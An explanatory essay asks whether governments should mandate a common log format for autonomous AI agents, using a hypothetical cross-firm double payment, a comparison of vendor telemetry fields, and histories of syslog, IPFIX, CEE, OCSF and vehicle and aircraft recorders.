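# Should governments mandate a standard telemetry format for autonomous AI agents?

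## What an agent's log contains and what a rule could fix

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that act on other systems, for example to send an email, change a file or pay a bill. A layer of ordinary software called the harness connects the language model to the tools. It passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and usually writes the log, which is a stored, time-ordered set of event records. Telemetry is a broader term for any records that a running system automatically emits about its own operation.

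*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them. When an agent does damage, someone has to read its log, often together with logs from other firms. Each product has its own log format, which raises the question of whether governments should require a single one.

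A legislator has to decide whether the law will require records and how much of their form to set in the statute. A ministry or regulator usually fills in the rest. The detailed lists of what to record tend to come from standards drafters, whose work can carry legal weight. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the law.

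### How a run produces records

Suppose firm A has built a purchasing agent for its own use. In EU terms, A is both the provider (the party that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name) and the deployer (the party that uses it in its work). The agent runs on a language model that firm B hosts. Firm C, one of A's suppliers, has its own agent that sends invoices and answers questions about them. A's agent pays C twice for invoice 4471, which was for €18,400.

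The run starts when an employee at A types an instruction to settle the week's approved invoices, a step that only A sees. The harness opens a record, which often holds less than one would expect. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent whose telemetry Anthropic documents in detail, logs the length of a user's prompt but omits the text by default.

The harness then calls B's model, sending it the instruction, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. B can therefore see all of that text and the model's reply, as can A. C and A's bank see none of it. A typical record of this step contains the model's name, how long the call took and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce).

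The reply contains a tool call, which is a request to run `pay_invoice` with certain arguments. The model only produces text and cannot move money, so the harness carries out the request after checking its settings or asking a person. The recipient and the amount are the effect-setting arguments, the values that decide what the call does. The bank receives these values but not the conversation that led to them.

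The bank then makes the payment, but its reply gets lost, so A's harness records a timeout. B's model receives the result only through the harness, which puts an error message into the next model call.

The loop repeats, now with a second agent. A's agent messages C's agent to ask whether the money has arrived. The transfer will take until the afternoon, so C's agent finds no payment and sends the invoice again. A's agent pays it, seven minutes after the first payment. Each firm logs its own half of this exchange.

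A handover between agents is simple to record within one product. OpenAI's *Tracing module*, the logging part of its toolkit for building agents, records which agent hands over and which takes over. But even a single system's records can be scattered across separate logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which every agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Handovers between firms are harder to record. In their survey of 90 studies, Wang and colleagues found that agent logs cover local steps well but record the links between agents, and the permissions under which agents acted, less consistently.

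A trace is the linked record of one task, and each timed step in it is a span. A's trace covers only A's systems, which makes it hard to find out why C was paid twice. A's harness may have re-sent the first request automatically, or B's model may have issued a new tool call after receiving the error. C's agent may have triggered the second payment by sending the invoice again, and the bank arguably should have refused a duplicate. These explanations put the loss on different firms, and nobody can choose between them from one log.

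### One payment in two logs

The bank matters here because it is outside the agent and its harness and keeps its own record of the same actions. Suppose A's harness writes its records the way Claude Code does, and the bank receives payment requests through its own agent software, which logs them in the format that Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are tools for programmers rather than purchasing agents, but their formats are public. The records of the first payment might then look like this.

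| | A's log (Claude Code's format) | The bank's log (Gemini CLI's format) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `claude_code.tool_result` | `gemini_cli.tool_call` |
| Tool | `tool_name`: pay_invoice | `function_name`: pay_invoice |
| Identifier of this call | `tool_use_id`: a unique value | no such field |
| Identifier of the prompt behind it | `prompt.id`, from A's harness | `prompt_id`, from the bank's software |
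| Arguments | absent by default | `function_args`: invoice 4471, €18,400 |
| Outcome | `success`: "false", as text | `success`: true, as a true/false value |
| Time | a date and time, as text | optional start and end times, as numbers |

Most of these differences are a nuisance and no more. A short program can turn `function_name` into `tool_name`, and text into a true/false value.

To join the two records, an investigator needs a correlation identifier, a shared value showing that records in different systems belong to the same action or task. A's log has an identifier for the call, but nothing in Google's list of fields corresponds to it. The two prompt identifiers come from different software and are unrelated. The invoice number could serve as a substitute, but A's log does not contain it. It would if A had switched on the logging of arguments, though Anthropic cuts off any value longer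 than 512 characters. Matching by outcome is misleading, because A's log shows one failed payment and one successful one, while the bank's shows two successful ones.

That leaves only timestamps for matching the two firms' records. Timestamps are enough to distinguish two payments made seven minutes apart, but not when an agent sends hundreds of payments an hour, some of them to the same supplier for the same amount. If neither firm recorded a shared value at the time, anyone processing the logs later can only guess at one.

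Other formats have different gaps. In OpenAI's format, the tool-specific part of the record includes the tool's input and output but no identifier for the call. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft set of common field names from the open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, recommends including the identifier but makes the input optional and warns that it may contain sensitive information.

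The fix can be simple. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used an agent in its customer identity checks. The tool-call logs were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from a customer's case number could not reliably find the calls behind the decision. The institution then added the case number to every tool call, and its internal audit could reconstruct the whole chain from that number alone. It could do this because it controlled the software at every point where the number had to appear, whereas Firm A has no such control over C's software or the bank's.

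When tracing is on, Claude Code attaches a trace identifier to its web requests to tool servers, and a receiver that stores the identifier can match its own records to the sender's. But tracing is off by default, and the identifier is not sent to third-party model providers. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, includes a request identifier for linking retries. This would help distinguish an automatic retry of A's payment from a new decision to pay, but the field is optional.

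### The layers of a logging rule

A law on agents' logs could settle any of seven things, and they are largely independent of one another.

| Layer | What the rule would settle | In the double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | Whether an agent must keep a log, and of which events | Whether A has a log at all |
| Fields | Which named items each record must hold | The invoice number, absent from A's log |
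| Meanings | What each item stands for | Whether "success" means that the tool replied or that the money moved |
| Encoding | How a file or message represents the values | "false" as text or as a true/false value |
| Transport | How records travel to the place that stores them | Already the same in both logs |
| Retention period | How long the firm keeps them | Whether C still has its messages when A's accountant finds the error |
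| Right of access | Who may demand to see them | Whether A can get at B's and C's records |

Strictly, a schema is a set of fields with their names, types and meanings, and a format is a schema together with its encoding. In practice people say "standard format" for any of the middle four layers, and much of the disagreement about standardising comes from this. An engineer who says that a standard already exists may well mean transport, while someone who objects that a standard would freeze a young technology probably means the fields, so the two are not really disagreeing. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both export their records through OpenTelemetry, and Google advertises this as giving "consistent formats" across a customer's tools, but as the payment shows, two products can share the transport and still have incompatible fields. The objection to fixing the fields has some merit, because Anthropic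 warns that the format of Claude Code's session transcripts changes between versions, so software that joins telemetry to them can break with any release.

Meanings are the hardest of the four to get right. A's harness wrote "false" because it received no reply, while the bank wrote "true" because the payment went through. Both entries are correct, but the logs would have contradicted each other even if the two firms had used the same field name and encoding. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that records with the same structure need not mean the same thing.

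A converter can usually handle differences in encoding, but not when a log stores only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. In the design of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the organisation that receives a request from another firm's agent logs each action it allows and stores the arguments only as a hash. In principle, A and the bank could compare these hashes without showing anyone the amounts. This works only if both write the amount in exactly the same way, because "18400" and "18,400.00" produce unrelated hashes.

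The outer layers matter at least as much. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows that Codex, its coding agent, exports no logs unless the user opts in, and Gemini CLI's telemetry is also off by default. A rule that only set the format would not change either default. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in their companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, summarise Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring that high-risk systems be technically capable of recording events automatically. A duty in those terms would not set a format, such as Anthropic's field names or Google's. Nor would it settle whether a log must be complete (containing every event it should) or tamper-evident (making later changes to stored entries detectable).

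Investigators may also have trouble getting access to the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. A therefore has more reason to keep its log private as the log becomes more useful to an investigator.

### Who needs the records to match

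How much of this a law should fix depends on what the records are for. Investigating an incident has the strictest requirements. If everything happened inside one firm, that firm's own format will do. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a log entry that ties each tool call to the session, the plan and the permission behind it, so that an investigator could list every call an agent made under a given permission after its plan had changed. Once an incident crosses firms, as the double payment does, the records also need a shared identifier and agreed meanings. Differences in encoding only slow the investigation. It is also unclear who should join the records. Bengio and colleagues give the task of keeping records coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, but A and C share no such layer and their agents just send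 each other messages.

Monitoring by the deployer requires much less. OpenAI says that when a security tool raises an alert about Codex's activity on behalf of its own staff, another AI agent reads the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool activity and the approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools people are using. One vendor's format is enough for both uses. A company with agents from five vendors would save work with a common format, and OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, a 2025 post, argues for one on the grounds that vendor-specific formats lock customers in. These are good reasons for a buyer to ask for a standard but weaker reasons for a legislator to impose one, since the buyer can also convert the records or put the demand in a contract.

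Whether an authority needs a common format depends on how it supervises firms. An inspector who examines one firm at a time can use that firm's format if the firm explains its fields. An authority that runs the same automatic check on several hundred firms' logs needs either a common schema or a converter for every product, which it must update whenever a new version changes the format.

Statistics across firms don't need correlation identifiers, because nobody has to follow a particular payment from one log to another, but they do need records that mean the same thing in each log. If an authority wanted to know what share of agents' tool calls fail, it might divide failures by records in each log. But Claude Code writes no tool-result record for a call that the user has rejected, while Gemini CLI's record of a tool call has "reject" as a possible value, so the two percentages would have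 different denominators. Giving the fields identical names would not fix this mismatch and would make it harder to notice.

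## How logging standards for networks and software spread

Since the 1980s, people who run networks have had to combine mismatched logs from equipment and programs by different makers. Engineers have repeatedly proposed common formats. A few are now almost universal, but others disappeared, including one that the US government paid for.

### Syslog

Eric Allman wrote syslog at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1980s to collect messages from his mail program. It came with Berkeley's version of Unix, and makers of other systems copied it because administrators found it useful. For about twenty years it had no official specification. When Lonvick (2001), in *The BSD syslog Protocol*, finally wrote one, he set out only the protocol's "observed behavior" and did not present it as a standard. A message in the old style looks like this:

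`<85>Dec 20 12:42:20 web01 login[35]: ROOT LOGIN ON tty1`

The number in angle brackets combines the kind of program with the urgency of the message (10 × 8 + 5, where 10 means security and 5 means "notice"). The time, the machine and the program follow, and the rest is free text. The time has no year or time zone, which makes logs from two countries awkward to compare.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, replaced this description in 2009. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) added a full date, support for all alphabets and a place for named values. A product can write `[payment@32473 invoice="4471"]`, where the number after the @ sign identifies the company that defined the field, so two companies' "payment" fields cannot be confused. The new version also separated the message format from how the message is sent. The IETF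 worried that otherwise every extension would define its own message format and small incompatibilities would build up.

Three years later, MITRE's *CEE Log Transport (CLT) Specification* noted that many platforms still depended on the old syslog format, and that some implementations could not handle characters outside basic English text. NXLog's *Log Formats* (2024), part of the manual for a log-collection tool, still covers both versions. Syslog became universal by standardising the format around a message, while both versions left each program to decide what to write about a given event.

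### NetFlow and IPFIX

Cisco introduced NetFlow on its routers in 1996. A router groups packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol into a flow, counts them and sends a short record of each flow to a collector. Operators used the records for billing, planning capacity and spotting attacks. Rival router makers then produced the same or nearly the same records because their customers already had collectors that could read them.

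In version 5 of Cisco's NetFlow, which was widely used, every record was 48 bytes long and every field had a fixed position. This made records fast to read, but left no room for the longer addresses of IPv6, and adding a field would have broken every collector. Version 9 solved the problem with templates, which tell the collector what fields each record contains. The IETF compared five candidate protocols, picked version 9 as its starting point and published the result as IPFIX (IP Flow Information Export) in 2008. IPFIX became an Internet Standard in 2013.

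An IPFIX device first sends a template, which lists the fields that its records will contain and the length of each. Template 256 might look like this:

| Element number | Registered name | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | sourceIPv4Address | 4 |
| 12 | destinationIPv4Address | 4 |
| 1 | octetDeltaCount (bytes sent) | 8 |

The device then sends records labelled 256, each made up of 16 bytes of values without field names. Suppose the maker later adds element 136, a one-byte field that gives the reason a flow ended. The device sends a new template, and its records grow to 17 bytes. A collector that doesn't recognize element 136 can still get its length from the template, skip it, and read everything else correctly.

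The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) maintains a public registry of element numbers, which gives the name, data type and definition for each one. Experts review proposed additions, so the list can grow without a new version of the protocol. A company that doesn't want to wait can define private elements, which carry the company's own number.

IPFIX templates address part of the worry that a standard would freeze agents' logs. Fields can change every month without breaking the software that reads them, as long as the device also sends a description of each record's layout. A collector can use the length of another manufacturer's private field to skip it, but cannot interpret it. A collector that misses a template also cannot read the records that depend on it until the device sends the template again, and a lot of equipment still exports NetFlow version 5. Network traffic was also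 easier to standardize than agents' actions, because every router handles packets and the protocols for those packets had already defined addresses and ports.

### Common Event Expression

Programs had no shared vocabulary for events like logins. MITRE's *Common Event Expression* (2008) gives the example of someone logging in as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine. One component logs "session opened for user root by LOGIN(uid=0)", a typical Linux system logs "ROOT LOGIN ON tty1", and the intrusion detector Snort reports a "POLICY ROOT login attempt". An analyst would recognise these as the same event, but a program needs a separate rule for each message.

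MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started Common Event Expression (CEE) in 2007 to fix this. Its founding members included Anton Chuvakin of LogLogic and Raffael Marty of Splunk, two companies that sold log-management software. They wanted to standardise almost everything about a log. In the last version of CEE, the root login might have looked like this:

`{"host":"web01", "pname":"login", "time":"2012-08-20T12:42:20-05:00", "action":"login", "object":"account", "status":"success"}`

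The **dictionary** supplied the field names, such as `host` for the machine and `pname` for the program. The **taxonomy** supplied a fixed set of words for classifying events, so that every product would label a successful account login the same way. The **syntax** defined how to write the record, for example in JSON, a common text format for data. The **transport** part covered how to send records securely and reliably. A **profile** described the fields and classifications for a particular kind of product or event. Profiles could extend one another, so one for auditing hospital web servers could build on a general one for web servers. All of them extended a core profile that required only three fields, for the machine, the program and the time.

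In principle, CEE would have settled the disagreements between A and the bank at most layers. MITRE's *News and Events* (2012) cites an article that lists Cisco, HP/ArcSight, McAfee and Microsoft as participants. *NIST EMAP Workshop* (Chuvakin, 2011) reported that NIST, the US standards institute, had made CEE part of a larger plan to automate the handling of event data.

Progress on CEE was slow. Chuvakin complained in 2008 that the founding paper had spent longer "in approval" than in writing. MITRE (2009) promised an architecture proposal by the middle of that year but did not release it until late August 2010 (MITRE, 2010). NIST's *emap dev days 2011 agenda* (2011) still set aside time for open questions across all the CEE specifications. The first public drafts of version 1.0 came out in February 2012, five years after the project began.

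Widely used software began to follow only at that point. Red Hat, the Linux company, launched a project called Lumberjack to put CEE into practice, with support from the makers of rsyslog and syslog-ng, two popular free syslog programs. The developers agreed to put a JSON record inside an ordinary syslog message, after the marker `@cee:`. In May 2012, Heinbockel, who led CEE at MITRE, wrote in *New Syntax Spec and updated Field list* that CEE would "basically adopt" Lumberjack's syntax.

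The agreement didn't last long. By October, on the Lumberjack developers' mailing list, Gerhards (2012) reported a shared concern that CEE was turning into a "big monster effort" that would need a complete software overhaul. Gerhards, who had written the 2009 syslog standard and developed rsyslog, suggested replacing `@cee:` with Lumberjack's own marker while few products used the old one.

### Did too many options kill CEE?

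Critics said that CEE allowed several encodings without requiring any particular one, so two products could conform to it and still be unable to exchange logs. MITRE's documents support this criticism. The *Common Event Expression Architecture Overview* (2010) required only "at least one" encoding at the lowest level of conformance. The *CEE Log Syntax (CLS) Specification* (August 2012) let tools adopt "one or both" of JSON and XML, an older and wordier text format. A firewall that wrote only XML and an analysis tool that read only JSON could both have conformed to the specification.

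MITRE had chosen this flexibility deliberately. Earlier standards had required XML, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as the biggest obstacle to their adoption. MITRE also expected conversion between encodings to be trivial. That was a little optimistic, since the 2012 syntax specification says conversion loses no data but also notes that JSON loses the data types of fields outside the core. Still, these losses are fairly small, and a free converter would have solved most of the problem.

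The critics also complained that MITRE had published requirements for transport protocols instead of a protocol. They were mostly right about this too, but MITRE did fully specify one way to send CEE events over syslog, which required JSON. Two products that followed that specification could have read each other's messages.

I think the field names were a more serious problem than the encodings.

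In MITRE's February 2012 draft, the smallest valid record used the field `p_sys` for the machine and `p_proc` for the program. By August these had become `host` and `pname`, so anyone who had implemented the draft had to rename two of the three core fields within six months. The August syntax specification is also inconsistent. The same field is `app` in its JSON example and `appname` in the matching XML example, so a converter would have to rename the field as well as change the encoding.

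Profiles could also have brought back the problem that CEE was meant to solve. MITRE's *CEE Overview* concedes that if every operating system maker wrote its own profile, they would all be using CEE and still have no shared vocabulary. They would have had to agree on one profile, which was the hard part. MITRE's *CEE Discussion List* includes a vote on whether field names should be flat or nested, and a thread with 55 replies about a unique identifier for events.

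The official reason for CEE's end, according to MITRE's *Archive*, is that the US government organisation sponsoring the work stopped funding it in 2013 because of "changing priorities". MITRE does not name this organisation. The cover of the 2008 paper names a NATO agency as that paper's sponsor, so CEE had more than one backer. MITRE gives the same reason for two other projects that lost their funding, so we can't tell from it whether the sponsor had lost faith in CEE.

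No group took over CEE, although MITRE offered to transfer the specifications, the rights and the website to any group willing to continue the work. Five of MITRE's other security standards moved to new hosts in 2014 and 2015, but the archive lists CEE as retired. A standard that many products depended on would probably have found a new host. CEE depended on one sponsor, which it lost about a year after the first widely used programs began to support it.

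A small part of CEE survives, but not its common vocabulary. NXLog's *Common Event Expression (CEE)* explains how to read and write JSON after the `@cee:` marker, which is roughly what the Lumberjack developers had built. In *Is there a standard for naming tag/value pairs when parsing*, a 2016 mailing-list exchange, Evan Rempel was still looking for standard field names three years after CEE ended. Balázs Scheidler pointed him to two vendor lists, Splunk's and ArcSight's.

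### Formats with a company or platform behind them

ArcSight, which sold software for analysing security logs, published its Common Event Format (CEF) in September 2006, before CEE began. A CEF message has seven fixed items, separated by vertical bars: the format's version, the device's maker, product and version, an event code, a name and a severity. Optional pairs of field names and values follow. The format is plain text, and MITRE described it as relatively simple to write and read.

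Other makers had a commercial reason to support CEF, since a firewall that could send it was easier to sell to a company that used ArcSight. CEF spread even though it was less open than CEE. In 2010, Chuvakin was still directing people to a page where they could request the specification by email. But the same value could still mean different things in different products. In a guide for Fortinet's firewalls, krajaa warns that CEF's priority levels run in the opposite direction to Fortinet's own, so a converter that copied the number unchanged would label an emergency as trivial.

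OpenTelemetry, the project behind the transport that Claude Code and Gemini CLI share, began as a merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus. OpenTracing, which dates from 2016, defined the function calls that a program makes to record a span but left others to write the software that carried them out. Google's OpenCensus, released in 2018, included that software. The two were incompatible, so the author of a programming library had to choose which project's users to support. The projects merged in 2019 under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts much of the free software that runs in data centres.

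OpenTelemetry offered free libraries for the main programming languages, a standard way to send data, and a program called the Collector that converts between formats. It also provided adapters so that programs written for its two predecessors, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, would keep working. Cloud companies and monitoring vendors adopted it because customers wanted to instrument their software once and be able to change vendors later, and because vendors wanted to avoid maintaining their own libraries in a dozen languages. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry reached graduated status, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's highest level of maturity.

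OpenTelemetry's field names took much longer to become stable than its transport protocol. The names for ordinary web requests became stable only in November 2023, four years after the merger that created OpenTelemetry. The final version renamed basic fields, for example from `http.method` to `http.request.method`, and many programs had to support both sets of names for a while. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are still a draft, and they cover a much newer technology than web requests, which had been standard for decades by 2023.

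The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is the closest thing to a second attempt at CEE. Amazon Web Services and Splunk announced it in August 2022 with more than a dozen other companies. It builds on a schema from the security firm Symantec and has a dictionary of fields, classes of events, and profiles and extensions that add to them. Like CEE, OCSF doesn't prescribe an encoding, which counts against the idea that CEE failed for that reason.

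The main difference is that OCSF had a large customer for the data from the start. Amazon's Security Lake, a service that stores companies' security logs, converts Amazon's own logs to OCSF and requires outside sources to deliver theirs in the same schema. OCSF leaves the encoding open, but Security Lake requires a particular file format, Parquet, so everyone who sends it logs has to use that format. Microsoft and Google have their own schemas for their security products, so a vendor that sells to customers of all three companies still needs converters.

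### What the successful formats share

Four conditions come up again and again in these histories.

| Format | Existing practice | Free working code | Large buyer or platform | Small core with extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog | Two decades of use before the first specification | Yes, with Berkeley Unix | Unix | Yes |
| NetFlow and IPFIX | Cisco's format | Yes, from several projects | Cisco's routers | Yes, with templates |
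| CEF | ArcSight's own format | Hardly needed for plain text | ArcSight's customers | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | Two earlier projects | Yes, from the start | Cloud and monitoring companies | Yes |
| OCSF | Symantec's schema | Yes, for the schema and its tools | Amazon | A few required fields, but a large dictionary |
| CEE | Syslog for transport, but a new vocabulary | Only in its last year or so | None | Yes, three core fields |

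CEE failed to spread even though it had a small core. It lacked a platform that gave other companies a reason to use it, and its code came late. *Announcing ceelog-0.1* (Trmač, 2012) introduced a first version of a tool for searching CEE records only months before the funding ended. Most of the successful formats began with software that people already used, and committees got involved later.

Six cases are too few to establish a general rule about standards, and they are not independent, since Gerhards worked on both syslog and CEE, and Splunk was involved in both CEE and OCSF. Knowing that a format succeeded also makes it easy to find a large platform behind it. IBM had a partnership with Cisco and built its Common Base Event format into several products, yet MITRE saw no noticeable effect on the industry, or even across IBM's own product lines, though MITRE was promoting a competitor and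 may have judged the format harshly. WebTrends' firewall format did not become a general standard either, even though it had only four required fields. The four conditions probably help, and a format without a large buyer seems especially likely to fail, but no combination of them guarantees success.

None of the successes involved a government mandate for a format. Public money did help produce two specifications, but it did not lead to their adoption. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored an earlier language for describing intrusions, proposed in 1999, which later merged into an IETF format that few products supported. CEE had its unnamed sponsor and NIST's encouragement.

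Requirements to keep logs did not produce a common format either. By 2008, financial, health and payment-card rules required American companies to log events. Each company had to show that it recorded the right events, but its products recorded them differently. MITRE cited this burden in arguing for CEE. Companies bought software to convert the logs, which met the requirements without a common format.

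Some evidence suggests that a government can help a standard spread through what it buys. Three of the MITRE standards that other organizations took over belong to SCAP, a set of formats for checking whether computers are configured securely. In 2008 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use SCAP-validated tools on their desktop computers, so vendors who wanted that business had to support the formats. CEE never had a comparable rule, and the federal order on agencies' logs came only in 2021. But two other MITRE standards, for sharing information about threats, survived without being part of SCAP, so the purchasing rule may not have been decisive.

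Nobody tried mandating a format in these histories, so they can't show that a mandate would fail. Chuvakin joked in 2009 that the government might dictate what logs people had, and added that this would be a good thing. CEE would not have been ready for such a mandate. MITRE had considered an "Event Class" that would let regulators define how products must report a given type of event, but nobody had fully worked out the idea when the last specifications appeared in August 2012.

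## Recorders required in aircraft, cars and trucks

Transport regulators, by contrast, have required recording for decades and have sometimes specified the format too. Their rules apply to whoever makes or operates a machine. The table shows what four US rules specify. It uses most of the layers from the double-payment example and adds accuracy and the physical connector.

| | Flight recorders | Event data recorders in cars | On-board diagnostics (OBD-II) | Truck logging devices |
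|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Airlines must carry one | None, but the rule covers any car that has one | Manufacturers must fit it | Most interstate truck drivers must use one |
| Fields | 88 for most airliners built since late 2002 | 15, plus others if the car records them | Emissions faults and engine readings | Eight automatic items, plus the driver's entries |
| Accuracy | Set for each field | Set for each field | Units and scaling set for each reading | Set for items such as location |
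| Encoding | Free, with documentation for decoding | Free, but a reading tool must be on sale | Fixed | One text file |
| Connector | Free | Free | A 16-pin socket | A choice of transfer methods |
| Access | Mainly accident investigators | The car's owner, with exceptions | Anyone with a reader | Safety officials and the driver |

### Flight recorders

The US first required flight recorders on large airliners in 1958. Early models recorded altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration by scratching lines into metal foil. Investigators could see how an aircraft had moved but often not why. In 1991 and 1994, two Boeing 737s rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs and Pittsburgh, and neither recorder had stored the rudder's position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, took more than four years to conclude that the second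 aircraft's rudder had most likely jammed and moved opposite to the pilots' command.

In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expanded the list of required parameters, the aviation term for fields. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* (2003) traces this change to a series of NTSB recommendations. In 2008 the FAA added three more parameters for the 737's rudder system. Much of the list's growth has come after investigators had questions they could not answer with the existing fields.

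The FAA sets a range, an accuracy, a sampling rate and a resolution for each parameter. The 2003 notice amended federal regulations partly to change the resolution of one parameter by just 0.1%. The eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* requires some parameters only "when an information source is installed", so an airline need not add equipment to record them.

The encoding is much freer. A typical digital recorder stores a stream of 12-bit numbers, each from 0 to 4,095, and the FAA does not prescribe which position in the stream holds which parameter. One aircraft might store the angle of its elevator (the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose) at position 14, with 0 standing for −30° and 4,095 for +20°, so 2,048 would mean about −5°. Another model might store oil pressure at that position.

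Investigators therefore need to know how each aircraft's stored numbers relate to real quantities, a relationship the FAA's *AC 20-141* calls a "correlation". The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024) requires enough correlation points to cover a parameter's full range, and enough documentation to convert the data. Aircraft of the same type with the same recorder installation can share one correlation. An appendix to the FAA's *AC 20-141B* contains a standard data format, but it is guidance and airlines can comply in other ways. The arrangement works because only a few specialist laboratories read recorders after accidents, and they can usually take days or weeks to do it.

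After a serious accident, the airline must keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB asks. US law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit sound, though it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. Many airlines also analyse data from routine flights, and the FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish anyone except for criminal or deliberate acts. Without such limits, pilots and airlines would have good reason to resist recording more than the minimum.

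The evidence that flight recorders improve safety comes from individual investigations. No trial has compared similar fleets with and without them, and flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The investigations are still persuasive evidence that recorders shorten the search for a cause, but finding a cause quickly does not always prevent another crash. When a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, its recorder had stored readings from two sensors that disagreed by about 20 degrees and the automatic commands that kept pushing the nose down. Indonesian investigators published this within a month. Regulators let the model keep flying, and another one crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

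### Event data recorders in cars

Carmakers began voluntarily adding event data recorders (EDRs) to airbag controllers. An EDR continuously overwrites a few seconds of readings and saves them when the car crashes. As EDRs became more common, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided to standardise what they recorded. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), known as Part 563, set uniform requirements for the accuracy, storage, crash survival and retrieval of the data, but only for vehicles whose makers had chosen to fit a recorder.

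The 15 compulsory fields in NHTSA's rule on event data recorders (EDRs) include speed, throttle, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. Speed must be accurate to within 1 km/h. One field records whether the EDR finished writing the file, so an investigator who finds a "no" there knows that data may be missing. NHTSA lets manufacturers store the data in any format, provided that a tool for reading it is commercially available. Bosch sells one that covers many makes.

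Even this fairly modest list had to be revised before it took effect. Manufacturers petitioned against parts of it, and in January 2008 the agency changed some sensor ranges and accuracies to match the technology of the time, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*. The agency also gave manufacturers more time, and the rule applied to cars built from September 2012.

The recording period has been much harder to change. Part 563 originally required five seconds of data before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2015, Congress told NHTSA to work out how much data investigators needed. The agency's study found that five seconds often missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which increases the number of speed readings from about 10 to about 200.

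Carmakers objected to the September 2027 deadline. If a crash cuts the car's power, the recorder has to save 20 seconds of readings to permanent memory on reserve power, and suppliers said this might require larger capacitors and new circuit boards. Safety campaigners replied that most cars needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA mostly sided with the manufacturers. Its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phased in the longer recordings from September 2028 to September 2031, almost sixteen years after the act of Congress, and gave small producers more time. The agency had estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per car.

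The manufacturers had unusual leverage because no US law requires them to fit an EDR. They warned that they might switch the recorders off in models they could not redesign in time, and NHTSA cited this risk as one reason for the delay. A rule that applies only "if equipped" can standardise a practice that is already common (campaigners put the share of vehicles with EDRs at over 99%), but if the regulator demands too much, manufacturers may remove or disable the recorders. Developers of AI agents could likewise turn logging off if a law set a format for logs without requiring them to be kept, since several products' telemetry is already off by default.

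The EU made event data recorders compulsory in new types of car from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. Drivers cannot turn them off. In the US, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others can read them only under listed exceptions. In the EU, authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis, and the recorder may not store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. The EU rules are therefore meant to make the data harder to use in a dispute about a single crash than they are in an American court.

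No one knows whether any of this has saved lives. NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefits in 2006 or in 2024, because it cannot tell how much of a later safety improvement came from better crash data. It can show that the records will improve. The old recording window covered less than 1% of the total time of an event at a junction, while the new 20-second one should capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing one. Neither version of the rule was designed to show whether a person or the car's software was driving. The engineering body IEEE has a standard for that and asked NHTSA to adopt it in 2026, but the agency declined because the request was outside the scope of the rule.

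### On-board diagnostics

On-board diagnostics came from air-quality regulators, who wanted cars to detect their own broken emissions controls. California designed the second version, OBD-II, and the federal government required it on all new cars and light trucks from the 1996 model year. The rules required a 16-pin socket and a set of fault codes from the standards of SAE, the automotive engineers' association.

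On any make of car, the code P0301 means that cylinder 1 is misfiring. Manufacturers define the codes that begin with P1, much like the private elements in IPFIX. The standards also fix how to interpret live readings. A scan tool that requests engine speed receives two bytes, multiplies the first by 256, adds the second and divides by four, so bytes of 11 and 184 mean 750 revolutions a minute. The arithmetic is the same for a Ford and a Toyota, so nobody needs a separate document for each model as they do for aircraft.

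Ford, General Motors and Chrysler at first used different electrical signals to send these bytes under OBD-II, and regulators accepted all of them until they required one method, CAN, from the 2008 model year. The list of permitted signals was short, and a standard OBD-II reader had to handle every one, so mechanics could plug in without knowing which signal the car used. CEE also allowed more than one format, which critics saw as a mistake, but it never required tools to read both JSON and XML.

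The fixed socket let states replace the exhaust test in emissions inspections of 1996 and newer cars with a check that took a few minutes. An owner can try to cheat by erasing the fault codes just before the inspection, but this also resets the flags that show which self-tests the car has completed. An inspector can turn away a car with too many unfinished tests. Like the "complete" field in an EDR, the flags let the inspector tell whether an empty list of faults means the car has none or hasn't finished testing for them.

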